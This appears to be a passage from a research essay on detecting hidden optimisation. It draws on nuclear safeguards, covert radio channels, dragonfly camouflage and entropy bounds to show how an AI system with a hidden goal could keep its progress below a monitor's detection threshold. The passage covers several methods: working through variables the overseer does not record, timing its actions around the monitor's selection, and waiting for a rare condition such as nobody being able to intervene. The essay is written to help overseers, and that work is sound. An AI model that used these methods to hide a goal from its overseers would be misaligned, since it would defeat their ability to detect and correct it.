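To keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 5%, each monthly test needs a threshold of about 2.6 kg, and the measured loss rarely reaches that when the true loss is 1 kg. A single test on the yearly total needs a threshold of about 5.7 kg, and the measured loss usually exceeds that when the true loss is 12 kg. Real monthly balances are even less informative, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. An error in measuring that stock distorts both monthly balances but cancels out of the yearly total.

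The yearly test also has the same chance of detecting a given total however the diverter splits it. An even split is simply a steady drift, so no test with the same false-alarm rate can beat the yearly total against it. If the diverter is free to choose the timing, the yearly test therefore gives the inspectors the highest detection rate they can guarantee. (Game theorists call such a contest an inspection game.)

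The disadvantage of testing only the full year's balance is that inspectors may not learn of a January theft until the end of December. *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences* (Avenhaus, 1984) expresses the aims of international safeguards as a high probability of detection and a short expected time to detection, which conflict. Running a CUSUM on the monthly balances is a reasonable compromise. Dividing up the record does no harm as long as the inspectors carry the evidence forward. Separate monthly tests fail because they discard every loss below the threshold. An overseer who reviewed an AI agent's logs and cleared each day separately would make the same mistake.

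### When ordinary behaviour is uncertain

All these limits assume that the observer knows exactly how an ordinary system drifts. Suppose a plant's scales may be off by a constant amount, so that its records could show a loss of up to 0.1 kg every month even when nothing is missing. If the scales are accurate, a thief can take 0.1 kg a month indefinitely. More months of data won't expose the theft, because the loss looks the same as a fault in the scales.

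In general, if the observer knows the ordinary drift only to within some margin e, the optimiser may be able to hide a drift of that size, and its total progress is then proportional to n:

total progress = e × n

With e = 0.01 and s = 1, the optimiser gains 100 after 10,000 steps, compared with 20 under the square-root limit, and 10,000 after a million steps, compared with 200. Its gain passes the limit after 400 steps. After a million steps, chance typically moves the variable by 1,000, so the optimiser is almost certain to end up well ahead.

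There are similar results for radio. According to *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (2017), a warden who doesn't know the constant noise level can't easily tell signal from noise, so on some channels the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to n instead of √n. However, *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) finds that the achievable rate falls to zero as the sender requires a smaller and smaller probability of detection.

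The warden can sometimes remove the uncertainty. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) points out that a warden can measure the noise during quiet periods and then recognise a transmission without knowing in advance when it will come. Nuclear inspectors can likewise correct for a faulty scale if they know that no material went missing during some earlier period. To do the same, an overseer of an AI system would need a period in which the hidden goal was certainly inactive. If the system has been drifting since its first day, its earlier record contains the same drift and can't be used as a baseline.

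Uncertainty about the ordinary drift is less serious if it comes only from a shortage of data. An estimate based on 10,000 honest steps has a standard error of 0.01, which matches the example above. But if the overseer keeps collecting honest data as fast as the optimiser acts, the standard error falls as 1/√n and the hidden progress again grows as √n. Hidden progress can keep growing in proportion to n only if there is an error that more data doesn't reduce, such as a real difference between the reference systems and the one under test.

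A crude monitor can have the same effect as an uncertain reference. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) considers a warden who checks only whether a reading exceeds a threshold. A sender who knows the threshold can vary the signal so that readings exceed it exactly as often as they would if nothing were sent. The sender can then transmit at a constant rate, even with very little power, as long as the receiver can tell the signals apart. A warden who kept the full readings could still notice the change.

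### Systems that magnify small pushes

In the basic model, a push keeps its original size, but in an unstable system it grows. At the 5% growth per step used earlier, a push on the first step is about 125 times as large after 100 steps. An observer of the whole path gets evidence only from the push itself, because an ordinary system would amplify it in the same way.

The optimiser should therefore push mostly at the start. With a budget of 0.02 nats and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best schedule shifts the average final position by about 82 after 100 steps, compared with 2 in the basic model.

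But the system also magnifies the noise, to the typical error of about 410 in the earlier example, so the optimiser's shift is still a fifth of what chance produces. Amplification therefore gives the optimiser a much larger effect for the same risk of detection, but doesn't make it more reliable. If a ball starts on a ridge between two valleys, for example, a hidden optimiser with this budget could raise the chance that it rolls into the preferred valley from 50% to about 58%. That may be valuable if a great deal depends on which valley the ball enters, but it is far from reliably reaching the target.

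### Many copies

Suppose an AI developer runs 100 copies of the same system, all with the same hidden goal. Each copy runs for 10,000 steps, and a separate observer watches each one. Every copy has its own budget of 0.02 nats and gains 20, for a total of 2,000. If one observer pools all the records, the copies share a single budget of 0.02 nats over a million steps, and their total falls to 200.

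Observing the copies separately also makes their combined progress more reliable. Chance typically moves their total by about 1,000, so with a gain of 2,000 they end up ahead about 98% of the time. Under pooled observation they would end up ahead only 58% of the time, the same as a single copy.

If the copies behaved as though their observers were separate but someone later pooled the records, the relative entropy would be 100 × 0.02, or 2 nats. The error rates of the best test would then sum to 0.32, compared with 0.92 for a test on one copy.

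Pooling gives this benefit only if the overseer knows which direction counts as progress in each record. Suppose half of the copies serve their goal by pushing a quantity up and half by pushing it down, as they might if they worked for buyers in some cases and sellers in others. The pushes cancel in a simple sum, although all of them are progress for the optimiser. If the overseer doesn't know which direction helps in which case, and each direction is equally likely for every copy, the error rates of even the best pooled test sum to at least 0.85.

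## Moving optimisation into variables the monitor does not see

An optimiser that moves a monitored variable in small steps makes little progress, because every step adds to the observer's evidence. It makes much more progress if it moves a variable that the observer doesn't record. Some insects approach their rivals this way.

### Motion camouflage

Movement usually gives an animal away, however well its colours match the background. In motion camouflage, a pursuer avoids this by staying on the straight line between its target and a fixed landmark, such as a bush. The target always sees the pursuer in the same direction as the bush, so the pursuer seems to stay still as it approaches. In another version, the pursuer keeps a constant compass direction from the target, as if the landmark were infinitely far away.

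Suppose a dragonfly flies north at 3 metres per second and a pursuer starts 10 metres to its east. The pursuer flies at 5 metres per second, moving north at 3 and west at 4. The gap shrinks to 6 metres after one second and 2 metres after two, and closes after two and a half. Until then the pursuer stays due east of the dragonfly, so an observer who records only the direction from the dragonfly to the pursuer sees no change.

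M. V. Srinivasan and M. Davey described the strategy in 1995, after studying the mating behaviour of hoverflies. In *Motion camouflage in dragonflies*, Mizutani, Chahl and Srinivasan (2003) used stereo cameras to reconstruct territorial flights in three dimensions and concluded that dragonflies actively disguise themselves as stationary. The dragonflies did this in six of fifteen encounters.

The target can still notice that the pursuer looks bigger and bigger. A pursuer 10 cm wide spans about 0.6 degrees of the target's view at 10 metres and 5.7 degrees at one metre. For small angles, the rate of growth is

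width × closing speed / distance²

At 4 metres per second, this is about 0.23 degrees per second at 10 metres and 23 at one metre. The cue is a hundred times stronger at one metre, but only a quarter of a second remains.

Broadclub cuttlefish mask even this cue when they hunt crabs. Over roughly the last metre, the cuttlefish turns its head white and passes dark stripes down its head and arms. Santon, Troscianko and colleagues (2025), in *Stealth and deception*, tethered 55 shore crabs on a floating ball and showed them growing ellipses on a screen. At high contrast, the crabs reacted less often to an ellipse with moving stripes than to one with still stripes or none. In 28 hunts filmed in the wild, cuttlefish moved their stripes faster when they approached faster. In a model of crab vision, the stripes produced about nine times as much motion as a similar hunting display without them, but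 most of it was downward instead of outward.

A detector that flagged any unusual amount of motion would therefore catch the cuttlefish easily. The stripes work because a crab's alarm responds mainly to expansion. This is the weakest grade of camouflage, since it only has to pass the monitor in use. The evidence that it works is indirect, because the experiment measured how British crabs react to a screen, not how often real hunts succeed.

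Dragonflies may lose nothing by camouflaging their approach. If the pursuer in the example flew at the same speed but always headed straight for its target, it would need 3.1 seconds instead of 2.5. Because the camouflaged path is also the faster one, flying it is poor evidence of an attempt to hide. According to a University of Maryland news story, bats hunting insects in the dark fly paths that are geometrically indistinguishable from the dragonflies', although looking stationary can't help them there. The exact strategy is also difficult to recognise. According to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, in an analysis of hundreds of prey captures, the paths fitted several guidance rules equally well.

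### The visible and the hidden part

The dragonfly's pursuit shows up in the distance but not in the direction. The same division applies to relative entropy, which splits exactly into two terms:

total = relative entropy of the visible variables + relative entropy of the hidden variables given the visible ones

Mathematicians call this the chain rule. An observer who records only the visible variables gets evidence only from the first term, so an optimiser can stay within its detectability budget while making the second term arbitrarily large.

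An example with two coins is enough to show this. In each round, someone flips coin A, which the observer can see, and coin B, which is under a cup. A hidden optimiser makes the coins match by turning A over whenever they differ. The observer then records A.

Without the optimiser, the four combinations of heads and tails each have a probability of 1/4, so the coins match half the time. With it, they always match, and the two matching combinations each have a probability of 1/2. The probability of what happens has doubled, which makes one bit of optimisation per round. (This averages over the optimiser's own results, not over ordinary ones.)

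Coin A copies a fair coin, so it still shows heads half the time, independently from round to round. After 1,000 rounds the optimiser has achieved 1,000 bits of optimisation, but no test of A alone can detect it, however long the record or fast the computer. No test of B alone can either, because all the evidence is in the relation between the two coins.

If the hidden coin B isn't fair, the optimiser can no longer match it every round and stay hidden. Suppose B lands heads 60% of the time. If A always matches B, A also lands heads 60% of the time, so over 100 rounds the observer sees an average of 60 heads instead of the 50 expected from a fair coin. To keep A exactly fair, the optimiser can make A land tails in an average of one in six of the rounds where B lands heads.

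| What the optimiser does | Coins match | A shows heads | Total bits per round | Bits visible in A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always matches B | 100% | 60% | 1 | 0.03 |
| Matches B as often as a fair A allows | 90% | 50% | 0.61 | 0 |

Perfect camouflage therefore reduces the number of matches by a tenth. The loss is far larger if the optimiser targets A itself. If its goal is for A to show heads, for example, every extra head appears in the record, and the square-root limit applies again.

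The delivery robot could use the method from the coin example. It might go past the station on exactly half of its trips, but choose the trips when a particular train is there. The robot would look ordinary to a monitor that logs routes but not trains.

### What an observer can reconstruct

An observer can sometimes work out a variable without measuring it. Control theorists call a system observable if its recorded outputs, together with known inputs, are enough to determine its complete internal state. For example, if a cart rolls along a straight track at constant speed, its positions at two known times are enough to calculate its speed and so determine its complete state. Recording only the speed would give the same reading every time, which doesn't show where the cart is on the track.

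The direction of an approaching dragonfly is like the cart's speed. If the target sees the dragonfly to the east, it could be a pursuer that starts 10 metres away and closes at 4 metres per second, or a harmless companion that stays 10 metres away. The target can learn more by swerving. If it moves one metre north, the direction of something 10 metres away shifts by 5.7 degrees, while that of a bush 100 metres away shifts by only 0.6. The pursuer has to see the swerve and copy it to stay camouflaged, and until it does, the larger shift reveals that it is nearby.

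Observability can also be a matter of degree. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) defines it through mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. An overseer could use this measure to place sensors where they share information with the hidden variables.

The coin example shows a problem with this. Once the optimiser matches the coins, A shares a full bit of information with B, so anyone who knows the rule can read B from A without lifting the cup. B is then perfectly observable by the usual definition. But that definition assumes the observer already knows how the system works, while an overseer is trying to find out whether an optimiser is there at all.

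If two systems produce the same visible record, better analysis of that record can't distinguish them. *Hidden kinetic correlations control collective phases of entropy-conditioned histories* (2026) compares such physical models. They have identical complete visible behaviour and dissipate the same energy on average, but their hidden events depend on the visible arrangement of particles in different ways. Only an observer with some access to the hidden events could tell the models apart.

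### Information the optimiser needs

It is harder for an optimiser to do without information than to keep its effects out of view. In the coin game, it has to find out whether the coins differ. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a general limit of this kind. They measure control by how much it reduces entropy, the uncertainty about a system's state, and compare controllers that take measurements with controllers that act blindly:

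entropy reduction with measurements ≤ best reduction without measurements + information gathered

Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that each bit a controller gathers lets it reduce entropy by at most one extra bit.

In the game with two fair coins, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether they match. Turning coin A over without looking leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so an optimiser needs a full bit of information to remove this uncertainty. If its judgement of whether the coins match is wrong in one round out of ten, it gathers only 0.53 bits. The coins then match 90% of the time, which reduces the uncertainty by the same 0.53 bits.

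An overseer can therefore look at what a system takes in as well as what it does. If B is unpredictable and no information about it reaches the optimiser, the optimiser can't match B better than chance. Cutting off that information is more reliable than looking for suspicious use of it. For example, a delivery robot may need train times to avoid crowds, and an overseer can't tell from a log of it reading the timetable whether it also uses the times for something else.

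The limit doesn't rule out optimisation without measurements. A controller can drain a tank by opening a valve, without knowing how full the tank is. The limit also depends on the number of bits, regardless of how much each one matters. Whether a particular door is unlocked is a single bit, but it could matter more than the states of a thousand coins. An optimiser that needs only a few well-chosen facts will barely change a measure of total information.

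### Energy and computation

Touchette and Lloyd also discuss a physical limit that follows from Landauer's principle, which connects information with thermodynamics. A controller that starts with no information about a system can lower the system's entropy only by raising the entropy of itself and its surroundings by at least as much, so an optimiser can change where this increase happens but can't avoid it.

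The minimum heat is too small to help the overseer. At room temperature, it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A 100-watt device gives off more than 10²² times that much heat every second, so no electricity meter would show the minimum heat from 1,000 coin matches.

Real computers use much more energy than this minimum, and a system that makes elaborate plans for a second goal might use noticeably more time or power. But if ordinary runs differ in computing time by about 10% and the hidden planning adds 0.1%, the overseer would have to average 10,000 runs just to bring the random error down to the size of the effect. They would also need to know how long the same system would take without the hidden goal, which is again the problem of finding a trustworthy reference. Some hidden goals also need hardly any computation, as in the coin game, where the optimiser makes a single comparison per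 round.

### Traces in the timing

Physicists have a similar problem with molecular motors, proteins that use chemical fuel to walk along tracks inside cells. An experimenter can often see where the motor is but not the reactions that drive it. If an opposing force exactly cancels the motor's progress, the motor steps forward as often as back. It may still be burning fuel, but the experimenter can't tell this from the order of its steps.

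Martínez, Bisker and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents*, look for signs in the timing of the steps instead. A film of a system at equilibrium looks statistically the same when it runs backwards. Fuel can break this symmetry, and the relative entropy between forward and reversed paths gives a lower bound on the energy that the system dissipates. Martínez and colleagues use the chain rule to split it:

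irreversibility = part in the order of the steps + part in the waiting times given that order

When the motor makes no net progress, the first part is zero, just as coin A shows nothing on its own. To measure the second part, the observer compares the wait between two upward steps with the wait between two downward steps. Running the film backwards turns pairs of upward steps into pairs of downward steps and vice versa, so a difference in their typical waits shows which way the film is running.

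They tested the method on simulated data. One test used paths of up to ten million jumps through a network of four states, two of which the observer couldn't tell apart. At the force where the visible flow vanished, two earlier estimates of dissipation fell to zero. The waiting times still revealed dissipation, and the estimate based on them came within 20% of the method's theoretical value once the record had more than 100,000 steps. In a simulated motor, the two kinds of wait had different distributions only when the motor had fuel.

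This success depends on comparing the right waiting times. Hartich and Godec (2021), in *Comment on "Inferring broken detailed balance in the absence of observable currents"*, criticise the simplest version of the formula, which ignores the direction of the previous step. They describe a motor on a flat grid that has no net supply of energy. Steps in one direction pass through a hidden intermediate stage and come after an average wait of 0.625 time units, while steps in the other direction come after an average of 0.375. Because these averages differ, the formula gives a positive dissipation, although the true dissipation is zero. (Hartich and Godec report a false value of 1.5 per unit of time. The probabilities in their example give about 0.4, but any positive value supports their point.) They accept the version that accounts for the previous step, which Martínez and colleagues used in their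 simulations.

Later work confirms that such false alarms are a general risk. *Milestoning estimators of dissipation in systems observed at a coarse resolution* (2023) explains that a coarse record can show dissipation in a plainly reversible system. *Milestoning Markov-jump dynamics* (2026) finds that this can happen even when the hidden events are much faster than the visible ones.

An incomplete record can also miss real driving. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017) notes that a set of variables may look the same forwards and backwards in time even when the whole system is far from equilibrium. *Lower bounds on entropy production from dynamical correlation functions* (2026) estimates the dissipation in a partly hidden network and recovers roughly half of it. Results on real data may be worse. *Waiting-time based entropy estimators in continuous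 space without Markovian events* (2026) lists limited data and misidentified events as continuing difficulties.

A computer dissipates energy whatever its goals are, so detecting dissipation wouldn't by itself help anyone who oversees an AI system. The more useful lesson is to record the timing of events as well as their order. A robot might make ordinary stops in an ordinary order but wait a little longer whenever the station comes next. Unlike a molecular motor, an optimiser that knows about the test could adjust its timing to look ordinary. This would hinder it only if its goal depended on the timing.

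### Watching the outcome

The overseer could instead record the outcome that matters. In the coin game, this means lifting the cup and checking whether the coins match. Fair coins match five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so the overseer would soon detect an optimiser that always makes them match. However carefully the optimiser controls coin A, it can only avoid this detection by giving up matches.

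This works if the overseer knows which outcome the optimiser wants. Otherwise, there may be many candidates to check. A system with 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs that could be secretly linked, and checking them all creates many chances of a false alarm. But the extra data needed is modest. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the overseer needs to wait for 24 matches in a row instead of five. If the optimiser makes a pair match only 60% of the time, the overseer needs about 680 rounds for an even chance of detecting it, compared with 68 for a pair already under suspicion. Recording all the variables is likely to be harder than collecting the extra rounds.

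An overseer who checks every pair of variables may still miss the optimisation. Suppose three fair coins are tossed, and an optimiser turns over the third whenever the number of heads is odd. Any two of the coins would still look fair and independent, so the overseer would have to examine all three together to notice the change. A thousand variables contain more than 166 million groups of three, and even more groups of four.

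Outcomes can also come too late to help the overseer, just as the dragonfly learns the distance for certain only when the pursuer arrives. When harm can't be undone, the overseer needs to watch something earlier in the causal chain. MacDermott and colleagues proved that an agent's aim also shows in the intermediate variables through which it has to act. For example, if every delivery passes through one gate, an overseer who can't follow each parcel to its destination can still learn a lot by watching the gate.

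### Changing what the monitor records

An overseer who can't record every variable can keep changing which ones to record. Suppose a system has 100 variables and the overseer can record ten of them each day. If the overseer always records the same ten, an optimiser that works through the other 90 will never be recorded there. If the overseer picks ten at random every morning, each variable has a 10% chance of being recorded that day and a better than even chance of being recorded at least once in seven days.

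Relations between variables take longer to find. Two linked variables both appear in the selection on only 0.9% of days, so the overseer needs 76 days for an even chance of recording them together. Even so, if one day's record of the pair is enough to expose the optimiser, and it accepts at most a 10% chance of exposure, it can work for only 11 days. A fixed selection might have let it work indefinitely.

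The optimiser must not learn the selection in advance, because it could then stop on the few days when the overseer records both variables and work without risk on the other 99%. The overseer can prevent this by recording everything and choosing afterwards which variables to analyse, but that helps only if it is short of analysts rather than sensors.

Random selection is most useful when the overseer doesn't know what outcome the optimiser wants. If the overseer does know, recording that outcome every day is better than recording it occasionally. Neither method covers a variable that the overseer hasn't thought of, so an optimiser that works through a hundred-and-first variable is as safe from detection as it was under the fixed selection.

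## Can perfectly camouflaged behaviour still be optimising?

An optimiser that works through an unrecorded variable can look ordinary and still reach its target, because the overseer's record is incomplete. Suppose instead that the overseer logs everything the system does and all the information it responds to, and that the log has exactly the reference distribution. No test on this log could distinguish the system from one without a hidden goal. Could the system still be optimising?

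### The argument for "no"

A short argument says that it could not:

1. To optimise is to make a difference. The amount of optimisation is the relative entropy between what happens with the optimiser and what would happen in the reference case.
2. The optimiser affects the world only through its outputs.
3. The rest of the world works the same way in both cases, so a difference in the outputs can shrink as its effects spread, but it can't grow.

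If the outputs have exactly the reference distribution, the difference starts at zero and stays there, so every later event is just as likely as it would have been without the hidden goal.

For relative entropy, the third premise is a theorem with a short proof. Call the system's outputs A and the next state of the world B. The chain rule lets us split the relative entropy of A and B together in two ways:

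D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B given A)

D(A and B) = D(B) + D(A given B)

In the first line, D(B given A) is zero, because the world responds to any particular output in the same way in both cases. In the second line, D(A given B) can't be negative, because relative entropy never is. Therefore

D(B) ≤ D(A)

The same reasoning applies to the step after B and to every later step. This is a case of the data-processing inequality and is related to the second law of thermodynamics. If every state is equally likely in the reference case, the theorem means that any order the optimiser creates can only fade, as a tidy room does when nobody tidies it.

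Suppose a system can set a lever to the left or right, and an ordinary system sets it at random. A gate opens 90% of the time when the lever is on the right and 10% of the time when it is on the left. A ball gets past an open gate 90% of the time and a closed one 10% of the time. An optimiser whose goal is to get the ball through always sets the lever to the right.

| Event | Reference | With the optimiser | Bits of optimisation |
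| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lever on the right | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Gate open | 50% | 90% | 0.53 |
| Ball gets through | 50% | 82% | 0.32 |

There is also a proof without formulas that a perfectly camouflaged optimiser's hidden goal can't make any later event more likely than it is in the reference case. If it did, an observer could feed the logged outputs into a simulation of the rest of the world and check whether the event occurs. That test would beat guessing, but perfect camouflage means that no test can. More generally, if no test on the outputs can beat guessing by more than some margin, the optimiser can't change the probability of any event by more than that margin.

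### What a small difference can buy

When camouflage is imperfect, the theorem provides a price list. Suppose the optimiser wants an outcome that has a probability of p in the reference case, and raises this to q. If the relative entropy of its outputs is D, then

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ D

The table applies this to the earlier budget of 0.02 nats.

| Chance in the reference case | Highest chance for 0.02 nats | Nats needed for certainty |
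| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 16.5% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 3.6% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1.25% | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.29% | 13.8 |

The optimiser can make the one-in-a-million outcome almost 3,000 times as likely, but it will still fail more than 99% of the time. It can add the most probability to outcomes that were already about 50% likely. A hidden optimiser with this budget can therefore sway close decisions, but it can't rely on getting anything improbable. The budget applies to the whole record, so a longer record doesn't improve the odds.

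Raising a probability from p to certainty takes ln(1/p) nats. Measured in bits, this is Yudkowsky's score for the outcome, provided the outcomes the optimiser wants are the ones at the top of the ranking. Making an even chance certain takes one bit, and a 1-in-1,024 chance takes ten.

These figures are averages over the optimiser's own results, as bits of optimisation are. The detectability budgets in earlier sections are averages over ordinary paths. The theorem holds for both kinds of average, but they give different figures for rare outcomes. With a budget of 0.02 nats averaged over ordinary paths, the optimiser could raise a 0.1% chance to about 2.4%. For 0.02 nats under either average, Pinsker's inequality limits any increase in probability to ten percentage points.

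### Which reference?

The first premise depends on the reference. Suppose a player wants every character in an online game to die at once. The game accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second and the player has an hour, so the player can choose among 2^36,000,000 sequences of inputs. If the reference is someone pressing keys at random, the player can cause the event only if random play had at least a 1 in 2^36,000,000 chance of causing it.

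But an unattended computer doesn't press keys at random. If the reference is an absent player, key presses are impossible in the reference case, so a perfectly camouflaged player would have to press nothing. If the player presses even one key, the relative entropy is infinite, and the theorem sets no limit on what the player can do.

A perfectly camouflaged system can still do a lot of optimisation towards its assigned task. The tidying robot from an earlier section achieves 11 bits compared with an empty room. A robot that has a hidden goal but behaves exactly like an honest tidying robot also achieves those 11 bits, and adds none for the hidden goal. The argument therefore excludes only optimisation beyond what an honest system would do.

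The theorem also holds only if the overseer uses the same reference to detect optimisation and to measure it. A robot with a hidden goal perfectly matches a reference estimated from robots that share that goal, but the theorem then guarantees only that the robot has no more influence than they do.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worries that if optimisation means doing surprisingly well, someone who knew everything would find no optimisers, because nothing would surprise them. Another commenter replies that what matters is the outcome's probability without the optimiser, whatever the observer believes. This seems right, since someone who is certain that the robot will tidy the room can still ask how likely a tidy room would be without it. They would still need a good estimate of that probability, which knowing more about the robot doesn't provide.

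### Effects that bypass the outputs

The second premise holds only if "outputs" covers every way the system affects the world. Besides sending messages, a computer gives off heat and uses electricity, and people or other programs may respond to these.

A system can also make a difference without doing anything unusual, because others know what it would do. A guard dog that sleeps all night may look no different on film from a harmless pet, but burglars who know about the dog stay away. An AI system could have a similar effect if its users avoided giving it instructions they expected it to resist. A complete log of its actions would then show no resistance, even though its tendency to resist had changed what people asked for.

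### Small causes and large effects

Small causes can have enormous effects without contradicting the claim that differences can't grow, because relative entropy doesn't measure the size of an effect. For example, someone might send a server 30 characters of code that start a program that transforms the world. If there are 100 possible characters, random typing would produce those 30 about once in 10^60 tries, so the sender's choice amounts to about 199 bits. In a reference case where someone types at random, the transformed world therefore has a probability of at least one in 10^60.

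The sender can't choose the result more precisely than 199 bits allow. If the program could pursue any of a vast number of goals, selecting one would require more code. The theorem limits only how far the hidden goal can change the probabilities of a system's effects, so even an ordinary-looking system may have huge effects.

The third premise also depends on listing events in causal order. Suppose a warning lamp shows whether the gate is open and is right 80% of the time. With the optimiser at the lever, the gate is open 90% of the time and the lamp is lit 74% of the time. That is 0.53 bits of optimisation at the gate and 0.17 at the lamp. If an analyst listed the lamp before the gate, optimisation would seem to grow from the lamp to the gate.

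In that order, the proof fails because the gate doesn't respond to the lamp. When the lamp is lit, the gate is open 80% of the time in the reference case and 97% of the time with the optimiser, so D(gate given lamp) isn't zero. It takes some care to find stages that satisfy the theorem when later events feed back into the system's next output. One solution is to treat the complete state at each moment, including all memory stored in the system and its surroundings, as a single stage.

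### The information behind the outputs

An optimiser can produce ordinary outputs and still achieve its goal by matching them to something else, as in the game with two coins. This effect can be large. Suppose a door's lock draws a new random 50-bit code for each attempt. An ordinary system that types 50 random bits gets in about once in a quadrillion attempts. An optimiser that learns each code in advance gets in every time, but its typing on its own still looks perfectly random. All 50 bits of optimisation are in the match between what it types and the lock's code.

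The theorem still holds if the first stage includes the code as well as the typing, because the relative entropy of the two together is 50 bits. An overseer who applied the theorem to the typing alone would wrongly conclude that the optimiser had achieved nothing.

Learning the code can also let a sender transmit far more than 50 bits. Suppose the door protects a channel that carries a million-bit message. A sender who knows the code can get all million bits through, compared with about a billionth of a bit on average without it. The limit that Touchette and Lloyd proved for controllers still holds, because it applies to how predictable the outcome becomes, and the outcome is already predictable without the code, since the door almost always stays shut.

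The theorem also doesn't limit what an optimiser can achieve through outputs that the monitor doesn't see. For example, if nobody records a robot's radio messages, the relative entropy of its driving limits only what the driving can achieve.

When a monitor does see everything, the theorem helps the overseer, because any summary of the log is a later stage and can't contain more evidence than the full log. In the lever example, the optimiser chooses the right every time, so five recorded choices would already look fairly suspicious. Someone who watched only the ball would see it get through 82% of the time and would need a longer record to reach the same suspicion.

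### Idle, waiting and inert optimisers

Suppose all the premises hold. Some systems that we might want to call optimisers can still leave an ordinary record.

An optimiser that has already reached its target can be perfectly camouflaged. In the ball and robot example from *The ground of optimization*, once the ball is at the bottom of the valley, the robot has nothing to do, and the ball stays where it is, as it would without the robot. A capped bottle of water also stays as it is, but Flint doesn't consider it an optimising system because its target set, the arrangements with all the water inside, is no smaller than its basin of attraction. The robot and ball, however, would return to their target from many other states, so they form an optimising system even when nothing moves.

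The idle robot also gets some credit under the measure based on differences, if we average over what might have happened. Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance of a storm that leaves the ball stuck behind a barrier. Without a robot, the ball would still be at the bottom after a year only 2.6% of the time, so a robot that always puts it back achieves about 5.3 bits. An observer who happens to record a year without storms would see the same path with or without the robot. Strictly speaking, though, the robot isn't perfectly camouflaged, because its paths differ from the reference in years with storms.

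Other optimisers behave ordinarily until some condition arises. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors, or to reach red things. Both goals produce the same behaviour in those mazes, so no record of that behaviour can show which goal the agent has. The difference appears only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

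An agent that wants red things is perfectly camouflaged in the original mazes, even though it doesn't intend to hide. The theorem correctly implies that its unusual goal makes no difference there. But this holds only when the agent's outputs match the reference, so we can't conclude that the goal would make no difference in mazes with blue doors.

The same problem can arise within a single environment if the condition is rare. Suppose a system behaves ordinarily in 999 runs out of 1,000, but in the remaining run guarantees an outcome that would otherwise have a 1-in-1,024 chance. It achieves ten bits of optimisation in that run, but only 0.01 bits on average, or about 0.007 nats, which is well within the limit of 0.02 nats. Over all runs, the chance of the outcome only rises from about 0.1% to 0.2%, so the listed figures are correct. But the average is a poor guide to the danger if the condition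 is something like "nobody can intervene".

Whether such a system is optimising while it waits depends on the definition. In Flint's terms, the states it passes through while waiting are in the basin of attraction if the condition is sure to arise eventually, because the system will then reach its target. If the condition may never arise, the system is better described as having a masked disposition, or as being outside its basin for now.

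The third case is a system that searches for the best plan but never acts on the result. An example is a computer that works out excellent chess moves but never shows them to anyone. Apart from its heat and electricity use, it makes no difference to the world. A general planning program can come close to this even when connected to cameras and motors, if it runs so slowly that its plans are always out of date.

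Flint's definition doesn't clearly exclude the inert planner. Flint treats a computer running gradient descent as an optimising system whose target is the state of its memory that holds the right answer. If a planner improves its plan step by step and corrects for changes to the stored values, it has such a target too. Only an observer who could watch its memory would see it recover from disturbances.

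### Effects or internal search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system does this depends on the algorithm it runs, so its input-output behaviour alone isn't enough to tell. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the only optimiser involved was the person who searched for a good design. Similarly, training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier doesn't generally search for anything.

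The two definitions disagree about some familiar cases.

| System | Makes a difference to the outcome | Optimising system for Flint | Optimiser for Hubinger and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | No |
| Growing tree | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot beside a ball that is already at the bottom | Only after a disturbance | Yes | Yes, if it plans |
| Planner waiting for a rare condition | Only once the condition arises | Only if the condition is sure to arise | Yes |
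| Planner that never acts | No | Only toward a state of its own memory | Yes |

The clearest disagreement is over trees. Flint counts a tree as optimising because it sprouts a new trunk even after someone cuts it down at the base. Hubinger and colleagues regard plants as following rules of thumb that evolution selected, without doing any search themselves.

Each definition has a drawback. *Defining optimization* points out that most attempts to define optimisation would include any simple system that heads for an attractor, although people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. A definition based on internal search avoids this problem, but to apply it, someone has to find the search inside the system. The definition could also leave out a system whose learned rules of thumb steer the world just as effectively as a search would. Hubinger and colleagues say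 it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives, which are what they ultimately worry about.

If optimising is defined as internal search, perfectly camouflaged behaviour can be optimising. A system could search for the best way to serve a hidden goal and find, at every step so far, that the best action is the one an honest system would take. It might, for example, expect a better opportunity later. The hidden goal would then be the reason for every action, even though the system would have acted the same way without it.

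This matters for predicting what a system will do. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system uses in its search from its behavioural objective, which is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. They expect the first to determine what the system does in unfamiliar conditions. A record of the maze agent's behaviour could fit either goal, but an observer who found "red" or "door" in its planning could predict where it would go when the doors are blue.

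### Pain without pain behaviour

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the mind. Logical behaviourists held that all talk of mental events can be translated into talk of actual or possible behaviour. In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), Putnam imagines "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. They still admit to pain in a calm voice. "Super-super-spartans" never admit to it and pretend not to know the word, so they behave just like people who really don't know what pain is.

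Putnam concludes that pain is a cause of behaviour and can't be the same thing as the behaviour. He compares pain to polio. Once doctors knew that a virus causes polio, they could find that a patient had the disease without any of the textbook symptoms, or had all the symptoms without the disease.

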